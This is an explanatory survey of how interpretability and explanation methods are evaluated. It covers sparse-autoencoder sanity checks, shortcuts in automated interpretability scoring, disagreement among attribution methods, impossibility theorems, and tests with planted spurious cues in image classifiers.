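- **Automated interpretability** uses language models twice. One reads text that activates a feature and writes a short description. Another reads the description and predicts which other passages activate the feature, and its accuracy is the score.
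- **Sparse probing** takes a concept, such as positive sentiment, finds the feature whose activity differs most between examples with and without it, and measures how well a classifier does with that feature alone. Guessing gives 0.5.
- **Causal editing** tests whether changing features changes one fact and leaves others alone. For example, an edit might swap some of the feature values for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo". The model should then place Paris in Japan but still report that people there speak French. The score averages success at the change and success at leaving the rest alone.

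### A test with known features

On a real model nobody has a list of the true features to check against. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, therefore made artificial activations from a list of their own. They drew 3,200 random directions in a space of 100 dimensions and built each activation by adding up about 20 of them in varying amounts. They then trained four SAE designs on the result, giving each the correct number of features and the correct sparsity. A true feature counted as recovered if some SAE feature had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with it. (Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones.)

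In the more realistic version, some features were common and others very rare. All four designs explained about 71% of the variance, even though TopK recovered 43% of the features and BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka recovered only 7 to 9%.

Almost all the recovered features were among the most common ones. This is expected from the objective, since a feature that appears once in 100,000 inputs contributes almost nothing to the average error. But rare features matter more for an audit, because a hidden behaviour that appears only under an unusual trigger would probably involve them.

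The designs differed much more when every feature was equally common. TopK recovered 99.9% of the features, while BatchTopK recovered 3 of the 3,200 and still explained about 67% of the variance. Korznikov and colleagues think TopK did better because its strict limit on every input leaves less room for alternative solutions. This result isn't a good reason to choose TopK for audits, because its advantage didn't carry over to their tests on real activations. The artificial features also appear independently of one another, unlike features in a real model.

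### Partly random autoencoders

For real activations, Korznikov and colleagues built three deliberately handicapped SAEs and gave them the same data and training as the ordinary ones:

- The **frozen decoder** fixes each feature's direction at a random value. Only the encoder and a few offsets can learn.
- The **soft-frozen decoder** also starts from random directions and lets them move, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting point.
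- The **frozen encoder** fixes the random weights that determine which inputs activate each feature. Training can adjust the activation threshold and the decoder.

If the usual scores measured how well an SAE finds real features, the handicapped versions should do much worse than the fully trained SAE. In the headline results, for activations from the small language model Gemma-2-2B, they scored 0.87 against 0.90 on automated interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 on sparse probing, and 0.73 against 0.72 on causal editing.

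Each of these pairs uses whichever handicapped version did best on that score. The full results for BatchTopK, with about 160 features active at a time, are less even:

| | Explained variance | Sparse probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

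"Match" is too strong for these results, because no single version matches the trained SAE on every measure. The 0.69 comes from the frozen decoder, which does badly on causal editing, and the 0.73 comes from the soft-frozen one, which does worse on probing. Across two layers of Gemma and one of Llama-3-8B, the trained SAE was significantly better on explained variance in all 30 comparisons, on sparse probing in 21 of 30, and on causal editing in 20 of 30. With only three training runs per version, some of the gaps that weren't significant may also be real. Still, the gaps are much smaller than most people would expect from components fixed at random.

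It also helps to know what a useless SAE would score. On causal editing it would get about 0.5, because an edit that changes nothing fails completely at making the intended change and succeeds completely at leaving everything else alone. A run on Llama-3-8B confirmed this by accident when a frozen-decoder SAE failed altogether, with an explained variance of 0 and probing at chance, but still scored 0.485. The fully trained SAE scored 0.527, so on that layer the score hardly distinguishes a working SAE from a broken one. The score separates the two SAEs better on the Gemma layer in the table, where the frozen decoder's 0.55 is close to 0.5 and the trained SAE's 0.72 is well above it.

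### Is the soft-frozen decoder random enough?

The soft-frozen decoder has the most striking results, so it is important to know whether it is a fair null. Korznikov and colleagues argue that it is. Gemma's activations have 2,304 dimensions, and the SAE has 73,728 features. In a space that large, the chance that any random starting direction lies within 0.8 of a given true feature is less than 1 in 10³⁰⁰. The soft-frozen SAE therefore almost certainly did not recover that feature by the standard of the synthetic test.

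But a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting direction leaves a feature a lot of room to learn. The feature can still have a component of 0.6 in any perpendicular direction, since 0.8² + 0.6² = 1, so it can reach a similarity of about 0.6 with a true feature. Two random directions in this space typically have a similarity of about 0.02, so a soft-frozen feature can line up with a real one about 30 times better than chance.

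The results suggest that this freedom matters. When Korznikov and colleagues tightened the limit from 0.8 to 0.95, the causal editing score fell only from 0.73 to 0.68. They take this as a sign that the score is insensitive to learned directions. But fixing the same kind of random directions completely lowers the score to 0.56, and explained variance from 0.69 to 0.43. So a small amount of movement accounts for most of the difference between a random decoder and a trained one. In an ordinary SAE they examined, the directions were still close to their random starting points after 5% of training, when explained variance had already reached 0.80, close to its final 0.86. A soft-frozen SAE may therefore be more like an ordinary SAE stopped early than a random one.

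The frozen-decoder SAE has a completely random decoder, but its encoder is trained. Sparse probing and automated interpretability depend only on when each feature is active, which the encoder determines, so the proper null for those two scores is the frozen encoder. It scored 0.64 on sparse probing, where guessing gives 0.5 and the trained SAE gets 0.72, and only about 30% of its features scored above 0.7 on automated interpretability. Automated interpretability therefore distinguishes a trained encoder from a random one fairly well, and the closeness of 0.87 to 0.90 is weaker evidence than it looks.

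The sparse probing result is harder to dismiss, because a random encoder closes well over half of the gap between guessing and the trained score. Some of its tens of thousands of features will track a concept by luck, and the test picks the best. Korznikov and colleagues describe their findings as a criticism of the evaluations, not a verdict against SAEs. They recommend that anyone proposing a new design also train all three handicapped versions and report the gap on each score separately. This is a modest request, since each SAE takes about 12 hours on one GPU.

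### Autoencoders trained on random language models

Where the frozen versions randomise the tool, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) randomised the model, as in the weight randomisation tests for saliency maps, and then trained ordinary SAEs on its activations. Their paper, *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, used Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. In some versions they replaced all the weights with random numbers of a similar size, in others they replaced all but the trained codes for words, and in others they used the model as it was before any training. As a control, they fed the trained model fresh noise in place of every word, so that the same word never had the same code twice.

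For the largest model, the automated interpretability scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the control stayed close to chance. The gap between trained and random versions was wider for the smallest models, and earlier work had found that the score separated the two for a one-layer model. So the test gets less informative as models get larger, which makes it less useful for auditing large ones.

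The descriptions of the random models' features were accurate. Words stay detectable after random layers, as they did for the probes on BERT, so an SAE can find a feature that is active on one particular word, and a language model can describe it correctly. Heap and colleagues checked for such simple features by measuring how widely each feature's activity was spread over different words. In the trained model, the spread increased in later layers, as expected if features there represent something more abstract than single words. In the random models, it was generally lower and didn't grow. The average interpretability score didn't reflect this difference because an accurate description of a trivial feature counts as much as one of an interesting feature.

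The spread isn't a good replacement score by itself, since it was also high for the noise control, whose features meant nothing. Heap and colleagues call it a proof of concept. They claim only that a high average score doesn't show that SAEs learn something extra from trained models, not that SAEs learn nothing extra.

### Scores that don't depend on the explanation

Another weakness of automated interpretability is how its test questions are put together. In a common version called fuzzing, a language model sees a feature's description and a passage with some tokens (words or pieces of words) marked, and decides whether the marked tokens fit the description. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) checked whether simple rules could answer these questions without the description or the text.

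In tests of feature descriptions on Neuronpedia, a public website of SAE features, passages that activate a feature have marks on the strongly active tokens, and passages that don't activate it have marks in random places. The software sets the number of random marks by counting every active token in the first group, including weak ones, so the random passages get 3.6 marks on average and the activating passages get 1.9. Chen wrote a rule that ignores the descriptions and only counts marks, answering "no" when the count equals the number used for the random passages. Over 1,001 stored test runs on 500 features of GPT-2, an early language model, the rule was right 96.9% of the time, averaged over the two kinds of passage. The language models that read the descriptions were right 83.8% of the time.

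Chen gives the rule some help by supplying the number of marks the random passages have. A version that works out this number from the marks alone scored 90.2% on 500 new features, compared with 84.4% for the language models. Chen had fixed the analysis for this test in advance. The comparison was inconclusive on a small set of runs for Gemma.

Other versions of the test have other shortcuts. In simulation scoring, a language model predicts how active the feature is on each token, and the score is the correlation with the real activity. Neuronpedia cuts most of its GPT-2 passages so that the most active token is in the middle, and always predicting that the middle token is the active one scores 0.73. OpenAI's older test sets mix passages that strongly activate a neuron with random ones. On those sets, predicting the passage's true average activity for every token scores 0.29, even though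 this gives no information about which token matters. GPT-4 scored 0.16 using the descriptions.

A scorer may not use a shortcut even when one is available. Chen rebuilt the fuzzing questions so that both kinds of passage had the same pattern of marks. The counting rule's accuracy fell to chance, but the accuracy of Llama 3.1 70B, one of the original scorers, hardly changed, so it had not been relying on that rule. The one published difference between two SAEs that Chen could retest also stayed about the same. This is good evidence that the shortcut hadn't inflated those scores. It is unclear whether shortcuts have changed rankings more generally. Chen's test for that found no harm, but it also failed to detect a shortcut that Chen had planted.

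The risk is greater when someone trains a scorer on such questions, since training will find whatever works. A small model trained on the Neuronpedia passages without any descriptions reached 83% of the score of the same model trained with them. Chen recommends four checks for anyone publishing these scores:

1. Report the score of the best rule that ignores the explanation, next to the score of the real scorer.
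2. Cut passages at random positions, so that the active token isn't always in the same place, and keep the special token that marks the beginning of the text when computing activations. (Without it, the recomputed activations barely correlated with the stored ones.)
3. Give inactive passages the same pattern of marks as active ones.
4. For simulation scores, report separately how well the scorer picks out the right tokens within a passage.

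A scorer can pass on randomly cut passages. A commercial model called Jev averaged a correlation of 0.33 with the real descriptions and 0.01 after Chen shuffled them.

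## What to do when explanation methods disagree

Two methods can both pass a null test and score well on a benchmark, yet explain the same prediction differently. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists at technology and financial companies in the United States. Of these, 22 almost always used several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often run into disagreements between methods.

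### How often methods disagree

Almost all the interviewees thought it pointless to compare raw scores, because each method has its own scale. They looked at which features came out on top, in what order, and whether each one counted for or against the prediction. One had seen bankruptcy count towards a loan denial in one explanation and against it in another. Krishna and colleagues turned these habits into measures, including three that compare the top *k* features of two explanations:

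- **Feature agreement** is the share of the *k* features that appear in both lists.
- **Rank agreement** is the share that appear in both lists at the same position.
- **Sign agreement** is the share that appear in both lists with the same sign.

Suppose two methods explain the same loan decision, with a plus for features that favour approval:

| Position | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | income (+) | income (+) |
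| 2 | debt (−) | savings (+) |
| 3 | savings (+) | debt (+) |
| 4 | age (+) | postcode (−) |

Income, debt and savings are in both lists, so feature agreement is 0.75. Only income has the same rank in both, so rank agreement is 0.25. Income and savings have the same sign in both, so sign agreement is 0.5.

The study covered four datasets, eight models and six methods. Four of the methods were the gradient, gradient times input, Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad. The other two, LIME and KernelSHAP, need only the model's outputs. LIME makes many slightly altered copies of the input, fits a linear model to the original model's outputs for those copies, and uses the coefficients as scores. KernelSHAP estimates Shapley values, a concept from game theory. A feature's Shapley value is the average change in output when that feature is added, taken over every order in which the features could be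 added.

| Data | Methods compared | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Tables (criminal defendants, 7 features) | All 15 pairs | 10 pairs had negative rank correlation for some defendants |
| Text (news, top 11 words) | All 15 pairs | Rank agreement below 0.1 for most pairs |
| Photographs, scored by region | LIME and KernelSHAP | Feature 0.95, rank 0.85, sign 0.92 |
| Photographs, scored by pixel | Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad | Rank correlation 0.001 |

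Even random lists of features would partly agree. For the defendants, feature agreement used the top five of seven features, and two random lists of five share 71% of their features on average. The news texts averaged about 44 words, so two random lists of 11 words would share 25%, with a rank agreement of about 0.02. The two photograph results compare different methods as well as different units, so they don't show that scoring by region causes the agreement.

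Krishna and colleagues also ran a user study on how people settle disagreements between explanations, with 24 or 25 participants (the paper gives both numbers). Each participant saw five pairs of explanations of predictions about defendants. For each pair of methods, the team had picked the defendant for whom the two explanations correlated best, but participants still judged that 68% of the pairs mostly or completely disagreed. When participants chose one explanation over the other, they often cited the method's theory or publication date, or their own intuition about the case.

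Of the study's 14 participants who had met disagreements in their own work, seven used an arbitrary personal rule, such as a favourite algorithm, and five had no way to decide. These 12 make up the study's headline figure of 86%. The other two used another measure, such as a faithfulness score. The sample is small, but nothing in it suggests that practitioners had a good procedure.

### Different questions and plain errors

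On the tabular data, the gradient consistently agreed with SmoothGrad, and gradient times input agreed with Integrated Gradients, but the two pairs disagreed strongly with each other. This is the same split as in the two-feature example. The first pair estimates the effect of slightly changing a feature, and the second estimates the effect of removing it, so much of the measured disagreement may not come from errors in either pair.

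*Which Explanation Should I Choose?* (2022) extends this to eight methods, including all six in the study. Each approximates the model with a simpler one around the input, but they differ in how large an area they cover and how they measure error. The paper proves that no method is best for every area.

*GRANITE* (2026), a framework for finding where explanations agree, identifies correlated features as another source of disagreement. For example, a model might output *x*₁ and ignore *x*₂ in a dataset where the two are always equal. Computing Shapley values requires choosing a replacement for each missing feature. One version draws the replacement from the whole dataset, which gives *x*₂ a score of zero. Another draws only values that fit the features already known. Knowing *x*₂ then reveals *x*₁, so each gets half the credit. The first version is right for checking whether a lender's model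 uses an applicant's ethnicity. The second shows whether ethnicity carries information about the model's decisions, even if it isn't an input to the model.

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) lists five such choices, including the reference input and the treatment of missing features, and argues that anyone who reports an attribution should state them. If two explanations differ in these choices, an auditor should match the choices where possible and compare again before looking for a deeper conflict.

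Sometimes one method is wrong. Guided Backpropagation barely responds to a network's upper layers, so its maps shouldn't count as evidence about what those layers learned. LIME and KernelSHAP rely on random samples, and with too few samples either one can give different scores for the same input each time it is run. Running each method twice is an easy way to check for this. Krishna and colleagues avoided the problem by using enough samples for the scores to settle.

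### When the evidence fits several explanations

Two explanations can also disagree when they address the same question, contain no mistake, and fit all the available evidence equally well. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls this non-identifiability. A task is identifiable if exactly one of the permitted explanations fits best, and the paper argues that most of the common interpretability tasks aren't. More data of the same kind doesn't help, because both explanations would fit that equally well too. The paper distinguishes two causes, which need different remedies.

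Underspecification means that the observations are too limited to choose between explanations. Suppose an auditor tests a classifier on photographs of wolves in snow and huskies on grass. "It recognises wolves" and "it recognises snow" both fit every result. Underspecification mainly affects feature attribution, probes and SAEs, and the usual remedy is to restrict which explanations count, for example by preferring simple ones. This can select the wrong explanation, since "it recognises snow" might be simpler even if it is false.

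*Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (Thackshanaramana, 2026) found across 24 datasets that models with identical predictions could have substantially different attributions, especially when one model was tree-based and the other linear. Each attribution may be right for its own model, so an auditor can't explain a model by explaining a simpler one that gives the same answers.

Overdetermination means that a model has several mechanisms, each sufficient on its own to produce the same output. It mainly affects methods that intervene on a network's internals. In the paper's example, the input *X* is 0 or 1, two internal units *A* and *B* each copy it, and the output is 1 if either unit is 1. A researcher who switches off *B* finds that the output still equals *X*, and concludes that *A* carries the input to the output. Another researcher switches off *A* and concludes that *B* does. Preferring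 the smallest explanation doesn't help choose between these explanations, because they are the same size and the units are interchangeable.

A different intervention does settle it. Setting *X* to 0 and forcing *A* to 1 makes the output 1, which would be impossible if only *B* mattered. Forcing *B* to 1 instead rules out the explanation with only *A*, leaving the explanation that includes both units. This works because the example is small enough for us to know which intervention to try. In a large network, backup mechanisms may operate only in some contexts, and finding an intervention that separates them is an open problem.

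### What the impossibility theorems prove

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) examines whether a feature's score reveals how the output responds to that feature near the input, for instance whether the output rises or falls. Some papers cite it to support the claim that disagreement is mathematically unavoidable, but its result, though in one respect more worrying, is narrower than that.

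The main theorem covers methods with two properties. One is completeness, with the total measured against the average output on the reference inputs. The other, linearity, means that if the model simply adds up separate functions of each feature, every feature gets the score it would get from its own function alone. SHAP (the family of Shapley-value methods that includes KernelSHAP) and Integrated Gradients have both properties. For any rule that turns such scores into a verdict,

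sensitivity + specificity ≤ 1

Sensitivity is the chance of detecting a behaviour that is present, and specificity is the chance of ruling it out when it is absent, each measured on the model where that chance is lowest. Guessing by coin flip scores 0.5 on each, and no rule can guarantee a higher total.

A model with one feature shows why. Let the reference input be 0 and the actual input 1. Completeness alone then fixes the score at *f*(1) − *f*(0). Compare two models:

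- *f*(*x*) = *x*
- *g*(*x*) = 4*x* up to *x* = 0.5, and 3 − 2*x* after that

Both functions go from 0 to 1, so every complete method gives both a score of 1. At *x* = 1, however, the first is rising and the second is falling.

The theorem applies only to classes of models rich enough to include models that behave in any given way near the input and are piecewise linear elsewhere. ReLU networks of moderate size qualify. Linear models don't, and most attribution methods describe them correctly. The reference inputs must also include values outside the area of interest, which they nearly always do. The theorem doesn't cover the gradient, because the gradient isn't complete. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the gradient reliably detects whether the output responds to a sufficiently small change.

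The theorem concerns the worst case, but SHAP and Integrated Gradients also performed close to guessing on the kinds of networks people train in practice, in almost every experiment across five tabular and three image datasets. The gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on the tabular datasets, but no method did on the image datasets.

Later papers often misstate the result. *The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) describes it as a proof that completeness and linearity can't coexist, although SHAP has both. The theorem also doesn't imply that methods must disagree, because its proof constructs models for which all complete and linear methods give a feature the same score, whatever the model does nearby.

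*When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) examines more explanation methods, applied to tabular data. It defines an explanation as informative if it rules out some behaviour on other inputs that the prediction alone does not. Gradients are uninformative if the model could be any differentiable function, and SHAP is uninformative if the model could be a decision tree of any depth. Both become informative if the model is known to be simple enough, with limits on its gradients and curvature or on the depth of the tree. An auditor who knows nothing about how smooth a model is can therefore conclude very little from its gradient at one point.

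### Averaging, training for agreement and faithfulness scores

Averaging explanations makes sense when the methods estimate the same quantity with independent errors, but these methods often meet neither condition. In the two-feature example, the average of (2, 1) and (2, 3) is (2, 2), which ranks the features equally and doesn't answer either question.

When two features are strongly correlated, retraining a model with a different random seed can swap their importance ranking. Caraker and colleagues therefore average SHAP scores over 25 or more retrained models. The averaged ranking is stable, but interchangeable features come out tied. Because the average describes what the training process tends to produce, it can hide that the particular model being audited relies on only one of them.

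Schwarzschild, Cembalest and colleagues (2023), in *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem*, changed the model by adding a term to its training objective that rewards correlation between two explanation methods, the gradient and Integrated Gradients. On California housing data, the share of feature pairs that these two methods put in the same order rose from 87% to 96%. For SmoothGrad and LIME, which weren't part of the objective, it rose from 56% to 79%. On another dataset, accuracy fell by less than two percentage points.

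To check that the explanations were still meaningful, the researchers added random features to the data. LIME ranked at least one random feature among its top five for 11.8% of inputs with ordinary training and 9.1% with the new objective. The lower rate is mildly reassuring, but a model can learn to use a random feature by accident, and a high score for that feature would then be correct.

The training also made the models closer to linear, which the results of Günther and colleagues suggest could make explanations more informative. A developer might reasonably want that, but the training doesn't help an auditor who receives a finished model. If the developer trained for agreement, the auditor can't treat agreement as independent evidence. Schwarzschild and colleagues acknowledge that better consensus doesn't in itself make a model more interpretable.

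Faithfulness scores may not settle the disagreement, because they can disagree too. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) proves that three common scores can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. Two of them, sufficiency and comprehensiveness, test a selection of words. Sufficiency measures how far the model's confidence falls when only those words remain, and a smaller fall is better. Comprehensiveness measures the fall when those words are deleted, so a larger one is better.

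Suppose a classifier is 90% confident that "great, not boring" is a positive review, and two explanations each select one word:

| Selected word | Confidence with only this word | Confidence without it |
|---|---|---|
| great | 90% | 70% |
| not | 40% | 50% |

"Great" scores better on sufficiency, because the model's confidence doesn't fall when "great" is the only word left. "Not" scores better on comprehensiveness, because deleting it lowers confidence by 40 points, while deleting "great" lowers it by only 20. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that the choice of score must be justified by what people will use the explanation for. They are right, so a score can settle a disagreement only after someone has decided what the explanation is supposed to predict.

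### Why agreement isn't proof

Methods that share a step can share the errors it causes. When 0 stands for black, gradient times input and Integrated Gradients with a black reference image both multiply by the pixel's value, so every black pixel scores 0. This happened with gradient times input on the background of the MNIST digits. If a classifier relies on a black marking, the two methods will agree, but neither will show the auditor that the marking matters. Adding a third method that multiplies by the input would make the agreement look stronger without adding evidence.

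### Turning a disagreement into a test

A better rule is to turn the disagreement into two predictions about the model's behaviour and test them. In the loan example, debt counts against approval under one method and in favour of it under the other. If both scores describe the effect of small changes, the first implies that slightly more debt should lower the model's output, and the second implies that it should raise the output. The auditor writes down both predictions, changes the debt figure and runs the model.

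Each prediction has to follow from what the method measures. A valid test of a SHAP score replaces the feature with reference values, across different combinations of the other features. Simply increasing the feature isn't a valid test, because a positive SHAP score doesn't imply that this will raise the output. If both methods' predictions come true, the methods measured different things, and the auditor can keep the explanation that bears on the audit. If one prediction fails, the auditor has an empirical reason to drop that explanation.

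The same approach works for the other examples. A photograph of a husky in snow distinguishes a model that recognises wolves from one that recognises snow, and forcing one internal unit to 1 distinguishes between the explanations of the two-unit network. As in deletion tests, the altered input should still resemble those the model normally receives.

Direct testing can take many runs. Bilodeau and colleagues consider a model whose output can't change faster than its input, and ask whether it responds to any of ten watermark pixels. About 20,000 runs would catch a response more than 90% of the time, with no false alarms. The number of runs grows exponentially with the number of features, so an auditor can't test everything this way. Two conflicting explanations narrow the search to the features they disagree about. If no feasible test can decide between the explanations, the auditor should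 report both.

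## Testing explanations on image models with known faults

An auditor can check one explanation by changing the input and running the model again, but that doesn't show how often the method would reveal a fault that nobody has noticed. To measure this, researchers plant a fault. They train a model on data in which a false cue, such as a hospital's tag in the corner of an X-ray, appears with one of the labels. They then confirm that the model relies on the cue, because otherwise an explanation that left it out would be correct. Finally, they run the explanation method and check whether it reveals the cue, either by computing a score or by asking people what they conclude from the explanation.

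The main experiments, from 2020 to 2023, used convolutional networks, then the usual architecture for image classifiers. Researchers have since repeated parts of these experiments on newer models, and auditors of language models use a similar experimental design.

### Four kinds of bug

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020), in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, tried 15 attribution methods on four bugs:

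- **A false cue.** Every bird in the training set appeared against sky and every dog against a bamboo forest.
- **Wrong labels.** Someone had swapped the labels on 10% of the training images.
- **Lost weights.** Some of a trained network's layers had gone back to random values.
- **Unfamiliar inputs.** The network received images unlike its training data.

The network with the false cue could tell empty sky from empty bamboo with 97% accuracy, so it had clearly learned the backgrounds. Most of the maps highlighted them too, but how well a method scored depended on the ideal map used for comparison. One ideal map marked the whole background. On structural similarity (SSIM) to this map, 13 methods scored between 0.44 and 0.70, while SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, the two winners on ROAR, scored below 0.1. The other ideal map weighted the background by the method's own map of the empty scene.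 Every method scored at least 0.78 against it, and the same two methods scored highest. This second result is weaker evidence because it partly compares each method with itself.

The maps were less useful for the other bugs. A mislabelled image got nearly the same map whether the network had trained on the wrong label or the right one (SSIM of 0.73 to 0.99). Maps from Guided Backpropagation and its relatives again did not change when the network's upper layers were randomized. For pictures of clothes, some maps from a network trained on ImageNet looked like those from a network trained on clothes, although for most methods the two networks' maps ranked the pixels in unrelated orders.

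Adebayo and colleagues also asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company selling dog-breed classifiers. Participants saw photographs, the model's labels and saliency maps, then rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend the model. The median ratings for gradient, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients maps were 4, 4 and 3 for a normal model, and 1, 2 and 1 for the model trained on wrong labels. But participants mostly rejected that model because they saw that its labels were wrong, and they did the same in the tests with lost weights and unfamiliar breeds.

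The false cue was the only bug for which the maps seemed to matter. Most participants said the map hadn't highlighted what they expected, and the median ratings were 2, 2 and 3. Some people still recommended the model. The team notes that people might rely more on the maps for a task where they can't judge the labels themselves.

### A tag, a stripe and a blur

In that study, the researchers knew which cue to look for when they scored the maps. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, asked what happens when the user doesn't know. They trained models to estimate bone age from hand X-rays, grade arthritis from knee X-rays, and identify dog breeds. For each faulty model, the training images in one class had a cue, either a hospital tag, a pair of vertical stripes or a blurred background. For bone age, for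 example, the tag marked children in the pre-puberty group.

To confirm that a model relied on a cue, they took images without it that the model had put in some other class, and added it:

spurious score = P(model predicts the cue's class after the cue is added)

If a model puts 1,000 untagged X-rays in other age groups, and adding the tag moves 900 of them to pre-puberty, its spurious score is 0.9. Models above 0.85 counted as faulty, and models below 0.1 for every cue and every class counted as normal. This check is worth copying because it tests the model directly, without relying on any explanation.

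They then used SSIM to compare pairs of saliency maps in three ways:

| Measure | First map | Second map | Desired score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known-signal detection | Faulty model, image with the cue | Ideal map that marks only the cue | High |
| Cause for concern | Faulty model, image without the cue | Normal model, same image | Low |
| False alarm | Normal model, image with the cue | Faulty model, same image | Low |

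The cause-for-concern measure covers the case where an auditor has no images containing the cue. If the faulty model's maps look like a normal model's, nothing will alert the auditor. The false-alarm measure is high if a model that doesn't use the cue gets the same map as one that does.

The team treats 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and anything above 0.75 as high. These are the results for the hand X-rays:

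| Method | Tag: known signal | Tag: concern | Tag: false alarm | Blur: known signal | Blur: concern | Blur: false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.37 | 0.51 | 0.21 | 0.28 | 0.48 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.39 | 0.55 | 0.20 | 0.29 | 0.49 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.67 | 0.35 | 0.53 | 0.19 | 0.24 | 0.47 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.13 | 0.64 | 0.51 |

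All four methods picked out the tag fairly well when it was in the image, but none of them picked out the blur. Guided Backpropagation was best at showing the tag, but it also had the most false alarms. This may be because it partly detects edges, and a tag has sharp edges whether or not the model uses it.

The other methods also gave false alarms. Adebayo and colleagues compared the normal models' maps with the ideal map for a faulty model. For the dog classifiers, the gradient maps scored 0.76 on this comparison for normal models and 0.71 for faulty ones. So an auditor who saw the tag highlighted would have learned almost nothing about whether the model relied on it.

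The cause-for-concern scores are harder to interpret. The team concludes that the methods don't reveal an unknown tag, but for three of the four methods the scores are below 0.4, which is weak similarity by the team's own scale. The faulty and normal models' maps did differ, then, but perhaps not because of the tag, since gradient maps are noisy and noise lowers SSIM. It would be fairer to compare these scores with the similarity between maps from two normal models trained from different random seeds. In any case, an auditor usually has one model and no normal copy.

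They also tested two methods that don't produce saliency maps. TCAV measures how strongly a class depends on a concept that the user defines with example images. It detected the tag and the stripes when the user tested for them, but not the blur. When the user tested only medical concepts, such as the wrist and finger joints, the results didn't differ significantly between faulty and normal models.

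The other method, influence functions, ranks training images by how much each affects the model's error on a given test image. For a test image with the cue, a faulty model's top-ranked training images were more likely to contain the cue. This helps only if the auditor picks a test image with the cue and notices what the top-ranked images have in common. A standard quality score for these rankings, the share of top images from the correct class, improved for the faulty models.

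### Telling people what to look for

The 2022 paper also reports a study of 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model. The researchers told one group about possible false cues and told the other group nothing. Participants saw the model's predictions with SmoothGrad maps, TCAV scores, influential training images or no explanation, and again rated from 1 to 5 whether they would recommend the model. The medians were:

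| Explanation | Normal model, not told | Faulty model, not told | Normal model, told | Faulty model, told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

People who weren't told about false cues didn't reject the faulty models, whichever method they used. Among those who were told, only those using TCAV rejected the models. Adebayo and colleagues take this as evidence that the tools are unreliable in practice.

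The tools look a little better when compared with the no-explanation group. Without explanations, people who hadn't been told about false cues gave the faulty models a median of 4, and all three methods lowered this to 3, a statistically significant change. With SmoothGrad and TCAV, the faulty models also scored one point below the normal ones, whether or not people had been told. But telling TCAV users about false cues also lowered their rating of the normal model, so part of their rejection of the faulty models may have been general suspicion. Influential images gave a median of 3 in every case, which doesn't distinguish the models. Medians on a five-point scale are coarse, but they suggest that some explanations made people less confident in a faulty model without showing them clearly what was wrong.

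### A classifier in place of the user

An explanation might contain evidence of a fault that people can't see. In *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) tested this by replacing the human user with a trained classifier. For each cue, they trained 100 faulty models and 100 normal ones on pictures of simple shapes. The classifier learned from explanations of 70 models of each kind, then classified explanations of the other 60 models as coming from faulty or normal ones. The explanation method's score is the classifier's accuracy, and guessing gives 0.5.

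On flat shapes, Integrated Gradients scored between 0.72 and 0.83, depending on whether the cue was a small square, a stripe or noise over the whole image. On three-dimensional shapes it scored at least 0.98 for every cue, even on images that didn't contain the cue and belonged to an unrelated class, where a person would see nothing unusual in the map. Methods based on influential training images and methods based on concepts also beat guessing.

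Cardozo and colleagues present this as a reply to the 2022 study and suggest in their subtitle that some explanations may be effective for unknown cues. But their classifier learned from 140 models already labelled as faulty or normal, and the faulty ones all had the same fault as those in the test. An auditor looking for an unsuspected fault has no such collection. The result shows that the maps contain information about the fault, but not how to extract it without knowing the fault in advance.

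Their criticism of the earlier measures is stronger. They used SSIM to score saliency maps of pure noise. The noise maps scored 0.965 for known-signal detection, close to the 1.0 for perfect maps. In the 2020 study, noise had scored almost zero. The score therefore depends heavily on how the maps are drawn and scaled, and it needs a noise baseline each time. On the classifier's test, the noise maps scored 0.51, as they should.

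### Heatmaps and similar examples

Saliency maps did help people in one large experiment on a classifier with a visible fault. For *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021) recruited 1,150 people to learn how the classifier behaves. Participants studied images with the classifier's answers and, in most groups, saliency maps. They then predicted its answers for new images without maps. One group got heatmaps that showed which parts of a picture stand out regardless of the model, to control for the possibility that any heatmap makes people pay more attention.

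One of the classifiers distinguished huskies from wolves by the background. After three sessions, people who had trained with GradCAM maps predicted its answers correctly 84% of the time, compared with 63% for people who had no maps and 61% for those with the uninformative heatmap. So people can discover a fault from saliency maps when the cue is visible, covers a separate part of the picture and appears in most of the examples. The maps helped somewhat with a classifier of leaves, but gave no overall benefit for a set of ImageNet pictures, half of which the model had got wrong. Colin and colleagues describe another team's study with artificial data, in which neither concept-based explanations nor edited images helped people identify the features that biased a model.

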